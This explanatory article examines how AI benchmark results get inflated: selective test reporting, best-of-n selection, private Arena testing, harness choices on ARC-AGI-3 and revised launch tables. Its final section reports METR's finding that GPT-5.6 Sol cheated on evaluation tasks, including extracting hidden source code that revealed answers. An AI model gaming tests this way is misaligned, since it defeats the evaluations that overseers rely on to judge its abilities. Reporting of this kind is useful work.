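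OpenAI compares Astra with its own GPT-5.6 Sol and with models from only two competitors, Anthropic (three Claude models) and Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash). It includes no models from xAI, Meta or any Chinese developer. Gemini has a score in only 8 of the 40 rows, and 13 rows have no competitor's score. Using a Flash model does not necessarily mean that OpenAI picked a weak Google model, since in July a Flash model had already outscored Google's older Pro model on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

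Developers can make a lead look larger by leaving out a rival. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI shows Astra ten points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, the nearest competitor in its table. The table omits xAI's Grok 4.6, which scored 67% to Astra's 69% when Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test. The two versions produce quite different scores, so the leads aren't directly comparable, but a buyer relying on OpenAI's table would not know that Grok was a contender.

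OpenAI labels eight of the rows "internal", meaning that it built the tests itself, and outsiders cannot easily check the results. Astra comes first in all eight, but four of them have no competitor's score.

The choice of tests can change a ranking even when the organization choosing them doesn't sell models. In OpenAI's table, Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 61.2 to 65.7 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis then upgraded one test in the index and added another, and the two models tied at 53 on the new version. Astra did well on both tests.

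### Innocent reasons for leaving out a test

A developer may drop a benchmark because it is saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In July, Sol scored 96.7% on a set of hacking challenges, and by September OpenAI had stopped reporting results on them. Saturation can't explain why OpenAI also dropped Toolathlon, which tests how well models use software tools, because the best score in the July table was only 61.7%. OpenAI also kept reporting GPQA Diamond, even though Astra scores 96.0% on it.

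Another good reason to leave out a test is that it is flawed. If so, the developer should be able to name the flaw, and should stop reporting the test even when its own model comes out ahead. Developers do not always stop reporting tests with known flaws. Baack and colleagues cite a July 2025 review of Humanity's Last Exam, which found that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the test's mentions in the 2025 launch announcements came after that review.

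Lack of space is a good reason to keep an opening table short, but not to withhold a result altogether, because a developer can easily link to a full list.

Rivals' scores can be missing for practical reasons too. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because these models refuse most of the questions. This is sensible, since a low score would reflect Anthropic's safeguards and not the models' knowledge. The footnote gives no reason why Claude Opus 5 and Gemini also have no scores on those tests.

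A dated list of every test the developer ran, ideally registered before it knew the results, would best show whether it dropped a test for one of these reasons or to hide a poor result. Internal messages about the decision would also help, but outsiders rarely see them. Without such records, outsiders can check whether developers drop tests more often when a rival is ahead. Developers that drop tests because of saturation should drop those with high scores regardless of who leads, whereas developers hiding poor results should mainly drop those they are losing.

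OpenAI's July and September tables allow a small version of this check. In July, a competitor had the top score on nine tests. Five of those are missing from the September table: GDPval-AA, SWE-Bench Pro, Toolathlon and two tests of handling very long texts. The other four returned, some in newer versions, and Astra led on three of them in September. OpenAI also dropped about five tests on which it had led, including the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But it had led on more tests than it had trailed on, so it dropped a larger share of the tests it was losing. With so few tests, the difference could easily be due to chance.

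Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence of selective reporting in their broader statistical comparison, but it would probably miss this behaviour because their sorting rule would still count a test that OpenAI featured in April and dropped by September as one that developers report. Detecting the pattern would require repeating the July-to-September count for many launches and several developers, and having outsiders rerun the dropped tests.

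## Choosing the best of several model versions or attempts

The term "best-of-n" covers two practices. A developer may test n versions of a model, or run one version n times, and publish only the highest score. Or it may give a single model n tries at each task and count the task as solved if any try succeeds. Publishing only the highest score inflates the result, because part of that score is luck that won't carry over to customers' use. Allowing several tries can show real ability, but customers have to pay for every try and then find the successful one.

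### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests n versions that are equally good. Each has the same true score μ, and each measured score is μ + σZ, where σ is the standard error of the test and Z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The version with the largest Z comes first, so on average

highest score = μ + σ × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected value of the largest of n draws. The largest draw is below some value z only if all n draws are, and the chance of that is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single draw is below z. The mean of this distribution is mₙ, which a computer can work out for any n.

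| Versions tested (n) | mₙ | Inflation if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the developer tested the winner again, it would score the same on average as the other 26. Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions, and going from 27 to 50 adds only 2.5 points.

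The same formula applies to repeated runs of one version. If scores on a fixed set of questions vary by 1.5 points from run to run, the best of five runs is about 1.7 points too high. Averaging the five runs, as Anthropic did for its Opus 5 chart, makes the figure more precise without raising it.

The result changes when versions differ in quality, as real ones do. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is still 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of 27 scores about 45 points above the average version. The real share of this lead is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 80%. If the developer releases the winner, its score is inflated by only 9 points, and customers get a model that is 36 points better than the average candidate. If the developer publishes the winner's score but releases an average version,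 the score is inflated by all 45 points.

### Several tries at each task

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The model is no better at any single try, but someone who can use whichever try works will get a solution about three times out of four.

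A benchmark's pass@k score is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks, so it depends on how evenly the model's successes are spread. Two models that both score 30% on a single try can therefore have different pass@4 scores. The score is 76% if the model solves every task 30% of the time, but 30% if it always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others.

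Majority voting also uses several tries, but it submits only the most common answer. This helps when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time improves to 68% with a majority vote of five tries. A model that is right 30% of the time drops to 16%, because the wrong answer usually wins the vote. The weaker model's pass@5 would be 83%, but that is almost no evidence of ability, since blind guessing would reach 97%.

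A developer can also use a checker, such as a second model or a set of software tests, to pick one answer from several. The score equals pass@k if the checker is perfect and is no better than that of a single try if it picks at random. If the checker picks a correct answer 80% of the time when there is one, the 76% in the example falls to 61%.

Users can reproduce majority voting if they pay for the extra tries and the answers are easy to compare, as numbers and multiple-choice letters are. They can reproduce selection by a checker if the developer supplies the checker or they have their own. A pass@k score is realistic for tasks where success is easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass existing tests, but not for legal advice that the user can't judge. For a hacking test, pass@k may be the most relevant figure, because an attacker needs only one success and can usually tell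 when an attack has worked.

When a developer reports the best of n benchmark runs, the score includes luck that users cannot reproduce. OpenAI reports each score as the maximum at any effort setting, so the gain comes partly from luck and partly from real differences between settings. A user could get the real part by choosing the same setting, but only if OpenAI disclosed which setting produced each score.

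### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among versions concerns Chatbot Arena, the voting leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors write their own questions, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Arena ranks the models using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used in sport, because average win rates would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents. The method gives each model a strength θ and predicts that model i beats model j with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). Arena finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to a points scale, on which a model D points ahead of another should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their contests. For a 100-point lead, that share is 64%.

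Arena lets developers test unreleased versions under code names, and it publishes scores only for publicly available models. A developer can therefore test many versions, release the one that did best and leave no public record of the others.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how much developers used this option. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 Arena contests and asked the models who they were and who had trained them. They traced 27 code-named versions to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

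These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves, and the three months included Meta's preparations for a major launch. More importantly, the researchers never saw the private scores, so they showed only that Meta could have picked the highest scorer out of 27, not that it did.

To measure how much private testing helps, the researchers ran an experiment with models from Cohere, where several of them worked. They submitted the same model twice under different names, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good release candidates. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

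In its published reply, Arena correctly objected that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. Each copy's 95% interval extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each score and 15 for the difference between them. But a developer exploits this noise by publishing only the higher score, which, with two identical copies and a standard error of 11 points, adds about 6 points on average.

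The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them. But a single pair is weak evidence of how much a developer's candidate versions usually differ.

### How much private testing adds

The size of the effect became the main point of dispute. Singh and colleagues first published a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, pointed out that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley-Terry model. The result therefore depended entirely on how wide the researchers had made the curve.

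In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulate votes and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them. Testing 20 different versions adds about 50 points in this simulation, according to both the main text and the appendix. A summary box still gives 100 points for 10 versions, apparently left over from the earlier draft, so 50 points for 20 versions is the better figure.

Most of those 50 points come from assuming that the versions differ in quality. In the paper, the standard error of an Arena score after N votes is about 347 / √N, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If 20 versions were equally good, noise of that size would raise the best one's score by only 12 points. To reach 50 points, the versions' true scores would need a standard deviation of about 26 points, and nobody outside the companies knows whether that is typical.

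When the versions are identical and their scores differ only by luck, the two sides' estimates are close. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds a similar estimate.

| Estimate of the gain from luck alone | Versions | Votes per version | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 50 | 3,000 | 17.7 |
| The same noise with the exact value of mₙ | 50 | 3,000 | 14.3 |
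| Arena | 50 | 3,000 | about 11 |
| Messing | 27 | 3,464 | 10 |

Singh and colleagues' figure is the highest partly because they approximate mₙ by √(2 ln n), which gives 2.80 for 50 versions instead of the exact value, 2.25. With a gain of 10 to 14 points, a model would win about 2% more of its contests. That is enough to reorder closely ranked models at the top, but not to make a mediocre model look excellent.

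Messing also calculated much larger effects in a sample with a median of only 163 votes per model. Choosing the best of 27 versions added 45 points when people voted and 56 when a single language model judged the answers with a single prompt. Averaging over three judge models and five prompts cut the 56-point gain to 32. At 3,464 votes per model, the typical number at launch on the real leaderboard, he projects gains of 10 points with human voters, 41 with the single judge and prompt, and 7 with the averaged judges and prompts.

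The gain with human voters shrinks because more votes reduce the noise. A single automated judge's preferences stay the same however many answers it reads, so most of that gain remains. The 41-point figure depends on the assumption that each version's luck with the judge is independent. When the same judge scores every version, some of its bias affects them all equally and can't help a developer choose between them. Messing was working for MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks, and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind.

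Arena argues that real differences between versions are not a problem, because part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. This is a good objection to calling the full 50 points inflation, since a developer that releases the version voters liked best is giving its customers that version. But "best" here means best liked by Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues note that a developer's final candidates often have different strengths, so the developer may choose a version because of its clear lead on Arena even though it is weaker elsewhere. In their simulation, a developer that tested many versions could rank higher than one that submitted a single version, even though the first developer's models were worse on average.

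Arena also argues that the effect of luck disappears as a released model collects new votes. This is true eventually, but developers advertise their rank at launch. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each and picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about 13 points too high. If Arena keeps counting the old votes, the score will still be about 8 points too high after 2,000 new votes and about 3 points too high after 9,000. Arena said it would mark scores as "provisional" until a model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove this bias immediately.

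### Who had access to private testing

Singh and colleagues accuse Arena of an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replies that it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer may submit as many versions as Arena has capacity for. Arena also says, according to The Decoder, that its rankings include only the final, released model, but this doesn't answer the complaint about selection, which happens before release. Arena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, which suggests that its earlier rules had not made this clear.

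Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Arena depends on the public's trust in its rankings. Cohere competes with the companies that the paper criticises, and it had entered its own models on the leaderboard. The study began after Cohere's researchers noticed that one of those models seemed to appear in few contests. Their co-authors came from universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT, and from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Singh and colleagues disclose Cohere's submissions and say that it had never tested private versions before this study. Arena counters that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

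### Access to voters' questions

Private testing also gives a developer data, because a company that runs its own model for Arena receives every question visitors put to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

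Arena objected that the paper's first version understated the share of open models, which Arena put at 40.9%. The revised paper's figures for the two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Whether the distribution is fair is still disputed. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the sampled contests, while the highest share for any model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena says that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience.

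Past questions are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To test how much a developer could gain from training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of that data in the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

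| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers conclude that Arena data improves results on Arena-style questions without making the model better in general.

Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions scored by an automated judge, not human votes, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation measured across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on this kind of question. The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without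 learning more facts. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can substantially raise a score on similar questions, but it does not show how many Arena points that would be worth, or that any company has trained its models this way.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the rankings, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes old and new votes measure the same thing, even though the mix of questions changes over time. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the order of the others.

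### The Llama 4 affair

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model rose to second place on Arena. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version it described as "optimized for conversationality", which was different from the one it released. TechCrunch reported that the released version ranked 32nd after Arena added it.

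Meta earned its rank with one version and released another that ranked 30 places lower, so the whole difference counts as inflation. Luck in choosing among 27 versions cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, since it would add only about 13 points after 3,000 votes each. The main cause must be that the two versions really were different and voters much preferred the one they could not download.

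Meta disclosed part of this. Its launch post attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could tell that the entry was unusual, but not how much lower the released model would rank. Arena said at the time that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the case without naming Meta, saying that one provider tested 27 private versions before making one model public, which ranked second.

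Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, wrote that this was "simply not true" and attributed users' mixed results to services that had not yet set the model up properly. His denial concerned training data, not Meta's use of a special version on Arena, which the company had disclosed.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used "different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun did not run the group that built Llama 4 and was leaving to start his own company, but he was senior enough to have heard how the group produced the results. His remarks describe choosing a version for each test, but they do not identify the benchmarks or show that Meta invented scores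 or trained on test questions.

Choosing a different version for each benchmark inflates a table of results much more than choosing one version for the whole table. Suppose a developer has five versions that are equally good overall. On any one benchmark, their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2, so their measured scores have a standard deviation of 3.6. Picking the best version separately for each of 10 benchmarks would put every score about 4.2 points above a typical version's. Picking the single version with the best average would raise that average by only 1.3 points. Most of that gain would reflect true scores rather than noise, and customers could use the version that achieved it.

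Epoch AI's rerun can't settle whether Meta did this on GPQA Diamond, because the gap it found for Maverick was well within the noise.

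## Scaffolds, computing budgets and scoring rules

A developer can raise a model's score without changing the model, by adjusting the scaffold that runs it, the time and computing power it may use, or the rule for what counts as a success. These choices matter most on agent tasks.

### What the scaffold does at each step

A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold to carry out its requests. To repair a program, the model writes a request to open a file. The scaffold opens the file, adds the contents to the conversation and calls the model again. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a benchmark score reflects every choice in this loop, including how the scaffold reads the model's requests, when it retries a failed step and when it stops.

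Scaffolds give models different tools and time limits. mini-swe-agent provides only a command line and kills any command that runs for more than 30 seconds. OpenCode adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and has no such limit. If a program's tests take two minutes, a model in mini-swe-agent has to start them in the background and wait. Testing seems to help. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which compares three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks, runs in which the model tested its work after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success.

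The scaffold also controls which earlier text stays available to the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run eventually exceeds the limit. The scaffold can then delete the oldest messages, which may contain important discoveries, or replace them with a summary, a method called compaction. Summaries can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. Many models also write private reasoning before each action. If the scaffold discards this reasoning, the model has to work out the situation again at every step.

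The number of retries allowed can affect a model's score because some failures have nothing to do with its ability. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies, allowed three retries per question and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. Scores differed between hosts, partly because some rejected requests or cut answers short.

The scaffold also enforces the computing budget. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* tests, a model may use 2 million tokens (pieces of words) of new text and reread 20 million stored ones. The scaffold displays the remaining budget after every turn and forces the model to submit its work when it goes over. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together and retested key models. The same models scored significantly higher.

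### How much scaffolds change scores

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The effect on single-step tests is much harder to detect. When Epoch tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when Epoch kept the same implementation. This spread is a good reason to distrust small leads on GPQA Diamond, but it isn't evidence that prompts or temperatures affect scores there.

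Developers' own scaffolds tend to produce higher scores than standard ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, finds that developers' reported scores usually exceed the best open-source results by a smaller margin, 2 to 4%, for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. It attributes this margin to prompt design, choosing among candidate answers and extra computing. The advantage counts as inflation if the developer keeps the scaffold private, but not if customers can use the same scaffold at a similar cost.

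Several studies from 2026 found smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared coding scaffolds with the model held fixed. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also found that the scaffold mainly affected token use, at least for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in all three harnesses, and the largest change in any model's average score was 5.5 points.

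In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages, the same model's score varied by 0 to 22.5 points across four harnesses, and no harness was best for every model. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered study that found differences of up to 28 points between harnesses on GAIA, a test for general assistants. It also cites a study of 66 configurations in which model rankings reversed between harnesses.

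Some of the large figures come from very small samples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test fell from 66.7% to 40.0% when only the scaffold changed. The test had 15 tasks, so GPT-4o passed four fewer. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its score moved by two tasks, or 13 percentage points.

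Scaffolds may matter less as models improve. In the survey of agent systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software repair, depending on the scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that gap is between the two models. Epoch also finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Two good scaffolds may therefore give similar results with a current model, but a scaffold that removes something the model depends on can still greatly lower its score.

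### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the benchmark, scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical human solver takes by the number the model takes, then squaring the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. This makes memory especially valuable, because a model that forgets what it has learned wastes actions, and halving the number of actions can quadruple the score.

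ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra on unpublished games at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness.

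| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

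Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, because Astra kept its earlier reasoning on the Provider Adapter and had less to work out again. At equal reasoning effort, the choice of harness changed the score by 36 to 81 percentage points. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored far higher on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

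ARC Prize reports single runs, so the differences within the Provider Adapter column may be noise. OpenAI reports the maximum score at any effort level, which here was the highest of six results. The six results average 98.3%, so reporting the maximum added less than two points, far less than the effect of the choice of harness.

OpenAI led its launch post with the 99.9%. A table further down has this figure in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the standard set-up. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness with two changed settings, but it did not give Astra's 62.7% in the post. Opus 5 had a further disadvantage. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had little time to test the model and ran it at high effort, not maximum.

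The table therefore shows Astra 92 points ahead of Sol, although its lead on the Standard harness was 55 points (62.7% against 7.8%). *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, notes that this is still an enormous improvement. TNW also admits that its launch coverage repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses, so the footnote did not prevent the mistake even among technology journalists.

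OpenAI had reason to know that Sol's 7.8% was a poor guide to what Sol could do. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had attributed that score to the official harness, which discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the benchmark's public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. The 38.3% comes from different games than Astra's 99.9%, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but it would have been a much fairer comparison than 7.8%.

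ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in capability but said it was not claiming that the model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. It also decided to publish and label results from both harnesses from then on. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. Someone who compared these scores with Opus 5's 30.2% from July without checking the harness could mistake a change of software for progress in the models.

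### What customers can get and which model is better

OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings its customers use. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, which both ChatGPT and its coding product Codex keep. A harness that discards this reasoning tests the model under conditions few customers would choose. Both settings are available to anyone who uses OpenAI's API.

The argument for a shared harness is that comparisons are informative only if the models are tested under the same conditions. If each company uses its own software, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model, more computing or adaptation to the test. In early testing of ARC-AGI-3, for example, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness's designers had built in their knowledge of certain games, and that knowledge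 didn't carry over to others.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a reply to OpenAI from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general API settings that are open to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

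Much of the dispute disappears once the two questions are separated, because neither calls for comparing 99.9% with 7.8%. For a customer who wants to know how well Astra can play these games through OpenAI's API, the relevant figure is 99.9%, which contains little or no inflation for that purpose because the settings are general and available. For someone comparing the models in the same harness, the relevant figures are 62.7% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5.

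Even the 62.7% figure does not fully settle which model is more capable. An identical harness can handicap models unequally, because a model trained to depend on its private reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. The Decoder reports a related complaint that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API, which lacked features that Claude's API already had. PolyWorkBench found that no single harness was best for every model, which suggests that this problem has no perfect solution.

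A buyer may also want to compare complete products, each running in its maker's preferred software at a stated cost. OpenAI's row doesn't allow this comparison, because only Astra ran in its developer's harness. NVIDIA claims that its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from about 30% to 100%. NVIDIA used the public games, so its result isn't directly comparable with Astra's, but it suggests that Opus 5 could score far above 30.2% with outside help.

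In tests of dangerous abilities, weak software around the model can produce a reassuringly low score.

### Changes to Astra's launch figures

OpenAI also changed its table after publication. For the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post from 3 September onwards. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, withdrawn it and restored it later that afternoon. It said the withdrawal was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

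The table below adds the figures from OpenAI's post as it stood on 10 September. The last column shows whether the first change made Astra look better or worse relative to the other models.

| Model and test | First version | Changed to | 10 September | Effect of first change on Astra's standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Better |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Worse |
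| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% | Better |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Better |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent browser vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Worse |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | Better |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Worse |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | Worse |

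OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers "represent our best estimate of available model performance". This explanation is plausible for some of the changes. The FrontierMath test has roughly 40 problems, each worth about 2.4 points, so Fable's drop of nearly 10 points represents four problems. But the general explanation does not cover why OpenAI changed each number and then changed most of them back.

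OpenAI also explained one figure in two different ways. It told Fortune that it might restore Sol's 5.5% on the browser vulnerabilities because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. In its post, OpenAI restored the 5.5% but said that customers using the maximum setting would not face the 300-turn cap under which Sol got that score.

The table only partly supports TNW's conclusion that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI. Four of the eight first changes helped Astra, including the largest, to Fable's mathematics score, and four hurt it. Most of the helpful changes later disappeared. The lasting changes gave Astra 0.2 points on one test and gave Claude models 1.5 and 1.9 points on another. OpenAI also raised the older Claude Fable 5's FrontierMath score from 87.8% to 90.2% between 5 and 10 September. The timing still matters because the flattering mathematics and hallucination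 figures were online on the afternoon when most readers could first open the page.

OpenAI made a lasting change before publication, raising Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in an embargoed draft for journalists to 99.9% in the public post. The two scores match ARC Prize's results on the Provider Adapter at maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI may simply have replaced the score at the top setting with the best score at any setting.

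Outside experts disagreed about what the revisions mean. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that a company can very quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that this helps its marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card for not stating how many questions the hallucination test contains. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said he was not surprised, because settings often change in the last days before a launch. He still wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

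### How scoring rules change the result

Evaluators also have to decide which tasks count and what to do when a model breaks the rules. Leaving out tasks usually has little effect on scores. Epoch drops 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used only 477 for GPT-5. Epoch calculates that its exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and for GPT-5 Mini the actual difference was 0.1 points.

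How evaluators treat cheating can matter far more. METR (2026), which tests AI models, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated in the same type of harness.

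| How METR counts cheating attempts | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

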